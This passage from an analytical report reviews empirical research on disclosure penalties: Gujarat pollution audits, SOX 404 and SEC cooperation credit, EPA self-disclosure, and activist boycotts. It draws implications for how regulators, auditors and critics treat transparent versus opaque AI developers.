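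Schilke and Reimann argue that the loss of trust can "incentivize concealment" and penalize people who comply with disclosure rules, even when their work is just as good as anyone else's. This is close to the response link, but they infer it from the loss of trust, and an audience's reaction does not show what the people being judged do next. In a summary for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann also leave open whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common. It should weaken if it comes partly from AI use seeming unusual.

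The form of a disclosure can matter too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) examines how the level of detail about AI use in news writing affects readers' trust, and reports that not every disclosure lowered it. The study describes a trade-off between readers' wish for more transparency and their trust in news written with AI. A developer's short notice and long technical report could likewise have different effects, even if both described the same fault.

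To test the disclosure penalty directly, an experiment would show customers, investors or journalists two AI products of similar quality. One developer would publish a fault and the other would say nothing. In a second version, an outsider would reveal the silent developer's fault. The experiment would need to measure purchases, investment or coverage as well as trust, because people can lose some trust in a company and still buy from it.

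### Auditors paid by the firms they audit

Laboratory games can test how an audience reacts, but they provide little evidence of how professional auditors behave when their income is at stake. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied such auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

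The plants chose and paid their auditors. Among plants that reported a payment, the average was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time), less than a proper set of measurements would usually cost. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often reported readings they had not taken.

The experiment covered 473 plants for two years. Researchers placed about half of them at random in a reformed system that differed from the usual one in four ways:

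- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plants had to accept them.
- A central fund paid each auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not when.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

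Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants in the usual system. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with a second measurement in both groups.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the repeat measurements | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

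The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Auditors in the usual system reported roughly 35 violations for every 100 found in the repeat measurements, while those in the reformed system reported about 86. For soot and other fine particles, auditors in the usual system reported 73 per cent of readings just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent in the repeat measurements. A reading slightly below the limit satisfies the rule and attracts less suspicion than an implausibly clean one.

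Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution in the reformed one, where they were assigned at random and their work was checked. Better auditors choosing to join the reformed system therefore cannot explain the change. The researchers introduced all parts of the reform together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. There is some weaker evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. Reported pollution in the reformed system jumped at the start of the second year, exactly when the accuracy bonuses began, but the researchers had not randomized that timing.

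Pollution itself fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) at plants in the reformed system. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. Part of the estimated fall is due to a few plants in the comparison group with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

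The regulator's penalties help explain why honest audits led only the dirtiest plants to clean up, since a bad report was most likely to bring those plants severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70 per cent of cases where a plant was at more than ten times the limit.

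These results bear on the response link. If stricter audits made firms hide, fewer plants should have submitted a report under the reformed system than under the usual one. In the first year, 70 per cent of plants in the reformed system submitted one, compared with 74 per cent in the usual system. In the second year the figures were 70 and 64 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. About three in ten plants submitted nothing in either system, although the regulator could in principle close them for it. Some had shut down or disputed that the rule applied to them. Duflo and colleagues also found signs that especially dirty plants in the usual system were avoiding the audit.

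An AI developer has more ways to hide information than these plants did. A plant could run its equipment more cleanly on the day of a visit, but it could not stop an on-site auditor from measuring its wastewater. A developer can keep fewer logs, run fewer tests or refuse access to a model's weights. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether developers would disclose less if their auditors became more honest.

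The findings about auditors carry over to AI more easily, because an AI company that hires its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest. If an invited audit reports no faults, the system may be safe, or the auditor may want to be hired again. Transparent developers may therefore not always attract more criticism, since a developer may open its systems to a friendly auditor and look better than it should. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat resembles the scheme of Bova et al., in which auditors lose money for faults they miss.

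Repeating an AI audit would be harder than repeating a pollution reading. Pollutants have numerical legal limits, and two teams can measure the same pipe with the same instruments. Two teams auditing an AI system may test different things and disagree about what counts as a fault. The second team would also need the same access as the first. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need a long time to learn how a client works.

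Gujarat's regulator later adopted much of the reform. Its revised scheme of January 2015 provided for random assignment of auditors, fees set in advance and repeat checks by academic auditors, according to 3ie, a development research organisation that funded the study. Several legal proposals for AI would also take the choice of auditor away from the developer.

### Letting inspectors choose their targets

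Randomly assigning auditors to firms does not determine which firms get audited. The Gujarat scheme in principle covered every eligible plant, so its auditors did not have to choose among them, but the state's own inspectors did because they had far more plants than they could visit. A companion experiment tested the effect of assigning some inspections to plants chosen at random.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* covered 960 heavily polluting plants, according to its project page at J-PAL, a research centre that runs policy experiments. Of these, 481 received extra inspections and 479 did not. Each plant in the first group was guaranteed a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of one in each later quarter, or about three visits a year on average. This more than doubled the number of inspections compared with the other group. Inspectors could not influence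 which plants received the extra visits.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, report that the additional visits only slightly increased plants' compliance. They attribute this to poor targeting, because the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors chose for themselves. The experiment changed both the number of inspections and the way plants were chosen, so they used an economic model to separate the two effects. They estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about plants' pollution.

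Auditors can have good reason to visit some sites more than others, so an uneven pattern of audits is not evidence of bias on its own. Gujarat's inspectors, for example, concentrated on plants they suspected of serious violations. The claim about AI is instead that some systems get more scrutiny because they are easier to examine.

AI auditors may also have less information than the inspectors did. Gujarat's regulator could enter plants and take its own samples, so it could form suspicions without relying on what the plants published. In the year before the 2013 study's audit experiment, it had inspected nearly 80 per cent of the plants that went on to submit audits. An AI auditor without such powers has to form suspicions largely from user complaints, news reports, black-box tests and developers' own disclosures. If it uses those disclosures to decide where to look, it could direct its attention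 to transparent developers even if it cared only about harm.

A regulator could check for this bias by drawing a small share of its targets at random, and it would keep most of the benefit of choosing targets itself. If it found serious faults in 40 per cent of the AI systems it chose and in 10 per cent of those drawn at random, its choices would be much better than chance. If the random audits also found serious faults in 40 per cent, and mostly in opaque systems it had not thought to examine, it would have reason to change how it chooses. The comparison works only if auditors get equally good access to both groups. Otherwise, a low rate of faults among opaque systems could mean that auditors were unable to find them.

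## Financial reporting: what happens to firms that disclose problems

Financial regulators have decades of records on firms that admitted faults in their bookkeeping and firms that stayed silent. American records are especially useful because US law requires companies to tell investors about such faults, and the faults of silent companies sometimes come out later. Researchers can then compare companies that had the same kind of problem but handled it differently. They can rarely do this for AI systems, because a fault in an opaque system may never become public.

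A restatement is a company's correction of financial statements it has already published. Internal controls are the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as a rule that two people must approve each large payment. A material weakness is the most serious category of flaw in these controls. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after several accounting scandals, requires managers to report publicly each year on whether their company's controls work. At larger companies, the outside auditor must report on this too. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, can take action against companies that mislead investors.

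### Few companies give the warning

In *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber examined companies that restated their accounts and had weak controls when they made the original errors. Only 32.4 per cent had reported a material weakness at the time. The others, and their auditors, had told investors that the controls were effective. The share reporting a material weakness fell over time, and better controls cannot explain the fall because every company in the sample had weak ones.

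Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they were larger, needed to raise outside money, or paid their auditor more for other services. They were more likely to report one if they were in poor financial health or had recently changed their managers or auditor. New managers may find it easier to admit problems they can blame on their predecessors.

### Early reporters fared worse

A follow-up study, *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015), tested whether companies that failed to warn investors about weak controls were penalized later, and found no evidence that they were. It covered 659 firms that restated their accounts between November 2004, when Section 404 took effect, and the end of 2010. Of these, 134 had reported a material weakness beforehand and 525 had not. When they restated, 314 of the 525 admitted that their controls had been weak. The other 211 did not,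 and some of them may have had sound controls.

The early reporters were more likely to suffer each of four consequences. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* gives the sizes:

| Consequence of the restatement | How much more likely for firms that had reported a weakness |
|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | About 6% |
| Class action lawsuit by investors | 5 to 10% |
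| New chief executive or finance chief within a year | 15 to 26% |
| New auditor | 6 to 9% |

Rice and colleagues controlled for the size of the misreporting, how long it lasted and how the stock market reacted to the restatement, among other factors. Early reporters also fared worse among firms with signs of deliberate misreporting, where failing to warn investors looks most suspicious. The SEC result is the least certain of the four, and the abstract of *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* describes the evidence as "similar, although weaker".

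Their explanation is that managers who have reported weak controls cannot plausibly claim later that they did not know their accounts might be wrong. Investors who sue over misreporting must prove intent, and an earlier admission helps them do so. Weber said in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, an article by the UConn School of Business, that the SEC also finds it much easier to pursue a company whose top managers have admitted knowing of a problem.

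If this is right, the SEC was behaving like the opportunistic regulator in Lambin and Raizonville's model, which pursues the cases it expects to win. But the study's data show only which firms the SEC pursued, so the reason is an inference. Being able to plead ignorance also gives managers a reason not to look for weaknesses. Pfaff and Sanchirico wanted to solve this problem with higher fines for firms that had not investigated.

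The largest difference was in turnover among top managers, and it is also the hardest to interpret. A board that knows its controls are weak may replace the finance chief to fix them, which could help the company. But the executives who lose their jobs are the ones who decide whether to report a weakness, so the risk of dismissal could discourage disclosure even where the company gains from it.

Weber believes the study explains a fair part of why companies reported fewer weaknesses over time. This would be only indirect evidence for the response link, because Rice and colleagues measured what happened to firms after they disclosed and did not test whether other managers noticed and chose silence as a result. Laxer audits could also have reduced the number of reported weaknesses.

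### Firms that never restated

These studies cover only firms that eventually had to correct their accounts. They therefore leave out firms that reported no weakness and whose errors never came to light, as well as firms that reported a weakness and repaired it before it caused an error. Rice and Weber caution that their results may not hold for firms whose weak controls never led to a restatement.

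The missing firms could make the true penalty larger or smaller than the measured one. Suppose 200 firms have equally weak controls, and half of them warn investors. After a restatement, the SEC acts against 30 per cent of the firms that gave a warning and 20 per cent of the silent ones. A study of restating firms would find that a warning makes SEC action one and a half times as likely. The effect across all 200 firms depends on how many in each group restate:

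| | SEC actions per 100 firms that warned | SEC actions per 100 silent firms |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings attract scrutiny, so 60 firms that warned restate, against 30 silent ones | 18 | 6 |
| Warnings lead to repairs, so 10 firms that warned restate, against 30 silent ones | 3 | 6 |

A warning triples the risk of SEC action in the first case and halves it in the second. The same figures for restating firms are consistent with both cases.

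Early reporters may also have had worse problems than the firms that stayed silent. A study described in CFO and CPA Practice Advisor compared about 14,000 auditor opinions on internal controls with frauds that came to light over the following three years. Reports of material weaknesses were associated with a higher risk of fraud not yet revealed. If early reporters were more often hiding fraud, the SEC and investors had good reason to pursue them more often.

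However, that study counted a fraud only when it led to a settled class action or federal enforcement. Rice and colleagues found that these outcomes are more likely when a firm has admitted to weak controls. Some of the apparent link between weak controls and fraud could therefore arise because admissions make fraud easier to prove. Neither study can fully separate worse conduct from better evidence, and any comparison of transparent and opaque AI developers based on faults confirmed by courts or regulators would have the same problem. *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of research on the whole act, describes the act's indirect costs and its benefits as far harder to estimate than its direct costs.

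### How a company breaks the news

How a company discloses an error also matters. In *SEC enforcement*, Files (2012) studied how companies handled restatements between 1997 and 2005 and which of them the SEC later sanctioned, controlling for how serious the restatement was.

Companies that started an independent investigation into their own misconduct were more likely to face a sanction. Files suggests the findings may have helped the SEC build a case. But among the 127 sanctioned firms in the sample, such an investigation lowered the fine by an average of $37.4 million.

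The SEC was also more likely to sanction a company that announced its restatement in the headline of a press release than one that put it in the text or a footnote. Files concluded that visibility influences the SEC's staff when they choose targets. This is the closest evidence in these records to the selection claim about AI, because the companies differed in how openly they presented an error and not only in the error itself. Severity could still explain some of the difference, since companies may put their worst errors in headlines because they expect the press to find them anyway, and statistical controls may not fully capture severity.

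Companies that announced their misconduct sooner after the violation ended, however, were less likely to face a sanction, and both they and their employees received lower fines. Reporting the restatement in a Form 8-K, the filing companies use for important news, or in an amended financial report also lowered the chance of a sanction, but only after 2001. In October 2001, the SEC published the Seaboard Report, which set out how it would reward companies for cooperating. The timing suggests that this policy may have changed how the SEC treated disclosure, although there were other changes in the same period, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

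These results do not support the claim that firms are generally penalized for openness. The SEC seems to have been lenient with firms that disclosed problems promptly, but it also seems to have used prominent disclosures to find cases.

### When a smaller fine is worth the risk

A company that cooperates is more likely to be fined, but the fine is smaller, so whether it gains depends on the sizes of the two effects. Files, Martin and Rasmussen (2019), in *Regulator-Cited Cooperation Credit and Firm Value*, examined 1,162 enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation by the SEC and the US Department of Justice. Regulators credited some companies for cooperating, mostly those that had reported their own violations or fixed the problem. Companies with credit paid $23.8 million (49 per cent) less on average, which implies an average fine of about $49 million without credit and $25 million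 with it.

In an early draft of this research, *The Monetary Benefit of Cooperation in Regulatory Enforcement Actions for Financial Misrepresentation* (2012), Files and colleagues estimated that cooperation raised the chance of regulators charging the company itself from 75.7 to 87.5 per cent. The draft used a slightly smaller sample, so combining the two sets of figures gives only a rough answer:

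- without cooperation, the expected fine is 0.757 × $48.6 million = $36.8 million
- with cooperation, the expected fine is 0.875 × $24.8 million = $21.7 million

Cooperation therefore saves about $15 million on average. With these probabilities, any discount larger than 13.5 per cent would lower the expected fine (1 − 0.757/0.875 = 0.135).

Being charged also has costs besides the fine, such as legal fees and lost customers. Cooperation saves $15.1 million in expected fines but raises the chance of a charge by 11.8 percentage points, so if those other costs are the same for every charged company, they would have to exceed about $128 million to cancel the gain. But Files and colleagues estimate that reputational losses are $756 million, or 70 per cent, lower for companies with credit. Some of that difference may reflect milder misconduct. In the draft, they found that cooperation was more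 common in cases that did not involve fraud.

The 75.7 per cent figure describes companies already caught up in an enforcement action. A company whose misconduct nobody has noticed should compare the expected fine for coming forward with its chance of being found out and charged. If coming forward leads to a charge 87.5 per cent of the time and roughly halves the fine, silence is cheaper whenever that chance is below about 45 per cent (0.875 × 0.51 = 0.446). At a chance of 10 per cent, the expected fine would be $4.9 million for staying silent and $21.7 million for coming forward.

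Companies whose problems are hardest to detect have the least reason to disclose them, as in Kaplow and Shavell's model. AI developers whose systems are hard to inspect would be in a similar position.

### Shareholder lawsuits

Files and colleagues found no association between the cooperation credit a company gets from a regulator and the outcomes of related private lawsuits. A company that reports its own violation may therefore halve its fine and still face the same claims from investors in court.

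Evidence on whether disclosure attracts such lawsuits is mixed. Rice and colleagues found more class actions against firms that had admitted to weak controls. In *Does Disclosure Deter or Trigger Litigation?*, Field, Lowry and Shu (2005) studied a different kind of disclosure, companies' early warnings to investors of disappointing profits. Companies that expect a lawsuit have more reason to issue these warnings, so a simple comparison can make the warnings look harmful. After allowing for this, Field and colleagues found no evidence that warnings trigger lawsuits and some evidence that they deter certain kinds.

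The two results may differ because an early profit warning corrects a figure investors rely on, while an admission of weak controls does not. The warning shortens the time in which people buy shares at too high a price, so fewer of them have losses to sue over. The admission tells investors that something may be wrong, and it later serves as proof of what managers knew. An AI developer that promptly publishes a specific fault and its remedy is closer to the company with the profit warning than to the one with weak controls, but the reverse is true of a developer that admits its testing is inadequate and then releases the product anyway.

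Lawsuits also appear to change what companies disclose. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, followed companies through 827 class actions over their disclosures, filed between 1996 and 2005. The companies provided less information after the lawsuits than before. This is more direct evidence for the response link than the decline in reported weaknesses, because it comes from the same companies before and after a penalty. But the lawsuits accused the companies of misleading investors, so the companies were not reacting to a penalty for honest disclosure.

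### What the SEC offers now

The SEC still bases its policy on the Seaboard Report, under which it considers whether a company policed itself, reported its own misconduct, repaired the damage and cooperated with investigators. The SEC's *Benefits of Cooperation With the Division of Enforcement* lists several companies that did so and paid no civil penalty. One of them, the Chinese cloud communications company Cloopen, reported accounting violations within days of starting an internal investigation. The SEC still charged it with fraud, which is consistent with the research finding that companies that disclose problems get smaller fines but may still be sanctioned.

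In February 2026 the SEC revised its enforcement manual. According to Jones Day's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Revised Enforcement Manual* (2026), the agency had given companies little guidance on cooperation in the 25 years since the Seaboard Report. A company now earns credit for self-reporting only if it comes forward before the staff learn of the misconduct from another source and before exposure is imminent. Miller & Chevalier's *SEC Updates Enforcement Manual for First Time Since 2017* notes that credit will "rarely be appropriate" once the media have covered the conduct or another regulator is investigating it. On the same day, federal prosecutors in Manhattan issued guidance that differs on this point, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC's Division of Enforcement Updates Its Enforcement Manual* (2026).

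SEC staff can recommend a reduced fine or no fine, but companies cannot know the reduction in advance. Quinn Emanuel's *Securities Enforcement Update* (2026) describes this credit as "discretionary and unquantified" and adds that the SEC now reserves agreements not to prosecute for exceptional cases. This uncertainty makes disclosing a problem less attractive to a cautious board.

A firm also has to guess the risk of staying silent, and the SEC has recently brought far fewer cases. The SEC (2026) reported 348 enforcement actions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, down from 456 the year before and 583 in fiscal 2024 (WilmerHale, *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One*, 2026). *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026) reports that actions against public companies and their subsidiaries fell from 56 to 16 in a year, the lowest number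 since records began in fiscal 2010.

The SEC noted cooperation by 53 per cent of the public companies and subsidiaries that settled in fiscal 2026. The year before, the figure was 73 per cent, and about nine in ten of those cooperating companies still paid something, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement Activity* (2025). There were so few cases in 2026 that the fall could be due to chance. The SEC may also have brought different kinds of case, or fewer companies may have thought cooperation worthwhile.

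The number of SEC cases does not show how likely the agency is to catch a company that stays silent, because its leaders say they are concentrating on fraud and serious harm to investors. If that likelihood has fallen, the same discount will persuade fewer companies to come forward. Better detection would persuade more of them, and WilmerHale expects a new SEC office that uses AI to spot anomalies earlier. This would make silence riskier even for companies that publish little about their own faults.

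## Environmental reporting: inspectors, campaigners and investors

Companies that pollute deal with inspectors, campaigners and investors, who respond to openness in different ways. American environmental regulators can inspect a plant whether or not it has disclosed anything, and researchers have used their inspection records to test whether inspectors come more or less often after a firm reports its own fault.

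### An offer to firms that report themselves

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy, under which a facility pays a smaller penalty, or none, if it finds, reports and corrects its own violations of environmental law.

Penalties under these laws generally have two parts. One punishes the firm according to how serious the violation was, and the other takes back the money the firm saved by breaking the rule. The agency waives the whole punitive part if a facility meets nine conditions:

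- It found the violation through an environmental audit or a system for managing compliance.
- No law, permit or settlement required the check that revealed the violation.
- It told the agency within 21 days.
- It came forward before a regulator would probably have found out.
- It corrected the violation and repaired any harm, in most cases within 60 days.
- It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
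- It had no closely related violation in the past three years, and its owner had no pattern of them elsewhere in the past five.
- The violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent danger and did not breach an existing order or settlement.
- It cooperated with the agency.

A facility that meets every condition except the first still gets 75 per cent off the punitive part of the penalty. In either case, the agency can take back what the firm saved by breaking the law. Stafford (2007) points out in *Should You Turn Yourself In?* that without this rule, a firm could break the law on purpose, confess and keep the savings.

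The EPA's audit policy is still in effect, and firms now file most disclosures through the online eDisclosure system. Goldberg Segalla's *Changes in EPA Audit Policy Q&A Promotes Voluntary Self-Disclosure* reports that roughly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020. In its recent "Compliance First" framework, the EPA stresses that the policy remains important, according to JD Supra's *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*.

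The agency does not promise fewer inspections in return. It once called such a promise "fraught with legal and policy obstacles", but added that firms with effective audits should comply better and that inspectors would probably take this into account.

### Inspections after a confession

Stafford examined about 631,000 facilities regulated under hazardous waste law, 325 of which disclosed a violation of some environmental rule in 2001. Stafford estimated how disclosing changed a facility's chance of a hazardous waste inspection in 2002.

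Simply comparing facilities that disclosed violations with those that did not could mislead, because a facility that expects an inspection has more reason to disclose. Stafford therefore modelled the facility's decision to disclose and the regulator's decision to inspect together. This method requires a factor that influences disclosure but not inspections, and Stafford used state laws that protect self-reporters from civil penalties. These laws encourage disclosure, but they do not cover violations that an inspector finds, so they should not affect where inspectors go.

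| Typical facility | Chance of inspection if it stayed silent | Chance of inspection if it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| All facilities | 1.87% | 0.04% |
| No detected violation in the past five years | 1.57% | 0.12% |
| At least one detected violation | 15.33% | 0.08% |

Disclosure cut the chance of an inspection by four-fifths on average across all facilities. Stafford concludes that facilities with poor records gained more, because their chance fell by about 15 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for those with good records. The proportional falls were similar, however, at 99 and 92 per cent respectively.

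Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, used different records and reached a similar overall result: regulators moved enforcement effort away from firms that had disclosed violations. An earlier draft (Toffel and Short, 2008) gives detailed figures for inspections under air pollution law. It covers 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed a violation. They matched each of the 688 with facilities that had not disclosed a violation, were in the same industry, and had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement in each of the previous two years. They followed both groups for up to five years.

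Inspections of the disclosing facilities fell by 17 per cent relative to those that did not disclose. The fall was 23 per cent among facilities with clean recent records, but disclosure made no detectable difference among those with a recent violation or enforcement action.

The two studies disagree about facilities with poor records. Stafford estimates that disclosure almost eliminated their inspections, while Toffel and Short found no effect. The studies concern different laws, and Stafford looked only one year ahead. They also define a poor record differently. Stafford counted any violation detected in the past five years, and Toffel and Short went back only about three years.

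Toffel and Short's result is easier to trust on this point because they compared each facility with both its own past and similar facilities. Stafford's estimate depends on a few hundred disclosures and on the assumption that the immunity laws affected inspections only through disclosure. When Stafford repeated the analysis for the 35,000 largest producers of hazardous waste, the estimated effect was about as strong but much less certain.

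Both studies count against the selection claim, at least for regulators, because inspectors did not concentrate on firms that reported their own violations. The inspectors behaved more like the regulator in Lambin and Raizonville's model that takes openness as a sign of compliance. In the earlier example based on that model, the more explainable algorithm led to higher fines unless the audit rate fell by about 71 per cent, so a fall of four-fifths would be enough but a fall of 17 per cent would not. A smaller fall may be enough in environmental reporting, because admitting one violation does not necessarily make others easier to prove.

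Inspectors also seem to have been lenient with firms that deserved it. Toffel and Short counted releases of toxic chemicals outside normal operations, for example from a ruptured tank. After disclosure, these fell by 20 per cent overall and by 23 per cent at facilities with clean records. At facilities with poor records the fall was 7 per cent, which could be due to chance. Inspectors eased off at the facilities that improved but kept visiting the others. However, companies report these releases themselves, so some of the improvement could reflect changes in reporting.

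### Confessing to paperwork

Disclosure is less informative if firms admit only to trivial faults. Stafford describes a 2004 study in which Pfaff and Sanchirico examined every case filed under the policy from 1994 to 1999. More than 90 per cent of the disclosed violations were failures in reporting or record-keeping. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested that some might be "red herrings", the kind of distraction they had warned about in 2000.

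Suppose a facility with a poor record is hiding a violation that would cost it $100,000 if an inspector visited. By Stafford's figures, it has a 15.33 per cent chance of an inspection in the coming year, so its expected cost is $15,330. If it confesses to filing a form late, the chance falls to 0.08 per cent and the expected cost to $80. But if Toffel and Short are right, the facility gains nothing by confessing, because inspectors continue to visit facilities with poor records as often as before.

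Firms may also have innocent reasons to confess mostly to minor faults. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm, and it waives only the punitive part of the penalty. Suppose a firm has a 10 per cent chance of being caught for each of two violations:

| | Broken filter | Late report |
|---|---|---|
| Money saved by the violation | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Punitive part of the penalty | $50,000 | $50,000 |
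| Expected cost of silence | $10,000 | $5,100 |
| Cost of confessing | $50,000 | $1,000 |

A firm that chose the cheaper option would confess to the late report and hide the broken filter, even if it had no plan to distract inspectors. The share of trivial confessions therefore cannot show how many firms were trying to deceive the agency. Such confessions seem to have remained common. Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018) reports about 545 disclosures a year through eDisclosure. More than half came under emergency planning law, which mostly requires firms to tell the authorities about hazardous chemicals.

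Few firms disclose their own violations. In 2001, about 5 in every 10,000 hazardous waste facilities did so. Inspectors visited only 3 per cent of facilities but found violations at about a third of those. They choose facilities they suspect of violations, so the rate elsewhere was probably much lower. But even if only 3 per cent of the unvisited facilities had a violation, that would be about 18,000 facilities, compared with the 325 that disclosed one.

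The likely reason is that facilities could stay silent with little risk, since inspectors had not visited almost 90 per cent of them in five years. In *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, Toffel and Short (2007) review earlier research and conclude that companies are most likely to confess when they fear getting caught. Facilities were more likely to report themselves after an inspection or a prosecution, or when the agency had warned that it would soon scrutinise their industry more closely. Openness often followed scrutiny, as with Twitter's image-cropping tool. An AI regulator that offered leniency but rarely inspected anyone could expect few confessions, mostly about minor faults.

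### Campaigners and companies with good reputations

Campaigners have no leniency policy, and a good reputation does not seem to protect companies from them. King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, used boycott data to test whether a reputation for responsibility earns a company goodwill that protects it when something goes wrong, or instead attracts campaigners. They found that companies with a responsible image were more likely to become targets.

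King and McDonnell counted the announcements a company made about its socially responsible activities in the six months before a boycott, according to Sharon Gilad's 2013 review in Jotwell, a journal in which academics recommend new work. Companies that made more announcements were more likely to face a boycott, as were companies with better general reputations.

King and McDonnell suggest two reasons. A company known for its good conduct raises expectations, so any lapse is more noticeable and more damaging. Campaigners also want publicity for their cause, and targeting a well-regarded company brings more of it. Gilad finds the result troubling because responsible companies come under pressure to do even more while irresponsible ones are largely left alone.

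King and McDonnell's result resembles the claim that auditors single out transparent AI systems, but they measured how much companies praised themselves, not how much the companies let outsiders check. A company can praise itself in a press release about a charity partnership while exposing very little. The result fits Lyon and Maxwell's activist, who punishes firms for publishing good news and hiding bad news, better than it fits a general penalty for openness. Gilad similarly suggests that campaigners may see through corporate claims. Cause and effect are also uncertain, because a company that expects a boycott may publish more good news to prepare for it.

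Fame is another possible explanation. *What Makes Firms Targets of Internet/Media Criticism?* distinguishes activists who monitor companies for bad behaviour wherever it occurs from those who strategically choose well-known companies to attract attention. It cites research by Lenox and Eesley on 552 campaigns against 273 American firms, in which less visible firms attracted fewer campaigns. Well-known companies probably also issue more announcements, so a count of boycotts can make the announcements appear to have attracted the campaigners.

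McDonnell and King studied 221 boycotts and found that the targeted companies made more claims about their good works afterwards. They interpret this as an attempt to dilute the criticism without answering it. The finding suggests that boycotts don't silence companies, which counts against the response link, although the extra material was all flattering. An AI developer could likewise respond to a damaging audit by publicizing safety more and giving auditors less access, and it would then appear more open in a study that counted its publications.

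### Why inspectors and campaigners behave differently

An inspector with a limited budget wants as many facilities as possible to comply. A firm that has found and fixed a violation has done some of the inspector's work, so the inspector can visit other facilities instead. A campaigner who wants publicity, by contrast, gains more from a lapse by an admired company than from one by a less admired company.

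The inspectors also have a continuing relationship with firms to protect, because firms would stop disclosing if disclosure led to more inspections. An official told Toffel and Short that the agency must avoid seeming to be "picking on companies who participate in the Audit Policy." A campaign group would gain little by sparing an open company, because it could not stop other groups from attacking the same company.

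The companies also disclosed different things. Firms under the Audit Policy admitted to breaking the law, and Toffel and Short argue that this is more credible than most voluntary gestures because the firm has something to lose by it. The companies in King and McDonnell's study advertised their virtues, which risks little and is as easy for an irresponsible company as for a responsible one. Nobody has compared how inspectors and campaigners react to the same disclosure, so some of the contrast between them may be due to the difference in what was disclosed.

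Finally, American inspectors, like those in Gujarat, do not depend on what a plant publishes, so an inspector who scrutinizes one firm less can always visit others. Campaigners have much less access. In this respect, journalists and independent researchers who study AI are more like campaigners than inspectors. A developer might therefore receive leniency from a regulator for reporting a fault and still face hostile coverage for publishing it.

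### Keeping quiet about good news

If campaigners prefer to attack companies that advertise their environmental achievements, a company might do better to hide its own. Researchers call this brownwashing or greenhushing. It is hard to detect because an outsider has to know what the company achieved as well as what it said.

Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, a working paper published in a journal the following year, found a setting where both were known. Between 1995 and 2003, 54 American electricity companies told a voluntary government register how far they had reduced their greenhouse gas emissions. The companies also had to file certified records of the fuel they burned, from which Kim and Lyon calculated their actual emissions. They measured the difference as:

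(reported reduction − actual reduction) / reported reduction

A company that reported a reduction of 100 tons when the true figure was 80 would score 0.2, because it exaggerated by 20 tons, or 20 per cent of the reported figure. If it reported only 50 of the 80 tons, it would score −0.6, because it left out 30 tons, or 60 per cent of the reported figure.

Many companies reported their reductions fairly accurately, but some exaggerated them and others understated them. Growing companies tended to exaggerate, which Kim and Lyon attribute to the companies' need for permits and good relations with regulators. Companies in states that had deregulated electricity tended to understate, especially when profits were low. Deregulation ended the guarantee of a fair return on investment, so these companies had to focus more on their shareholders. Kim and Lyon believe they played down their environmental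 work because shareholders might see it as a waste of money.

Outside scrutiny reduced both exaggeration and understatement in the reports. The exaggeration caused by growth was 64 per cent smaller in a state with average membership of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, than in a state with no members. The understatement caused by low profits was 29 per cent smaller, though the evidence for this effect is weaker. Companies understated less in states with many campaigners, which suggests that fear of campaigners was not their main reason for hiding achievements.

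However, scrutiny may have discouraged companies from joining the register. Kim and Lyon report from their earlier research that companies headquartered in states with many Sierra Club members were less likely to take part. The register's loose rules let companies choose how to calculate their reductions. Participants as a group reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas the companies that stayed out reduced their emissions. Those companies may therefore have been avoiding a misleading scheme, but anyone who judged companies by whether they disclosed would have preferred the worse performers.

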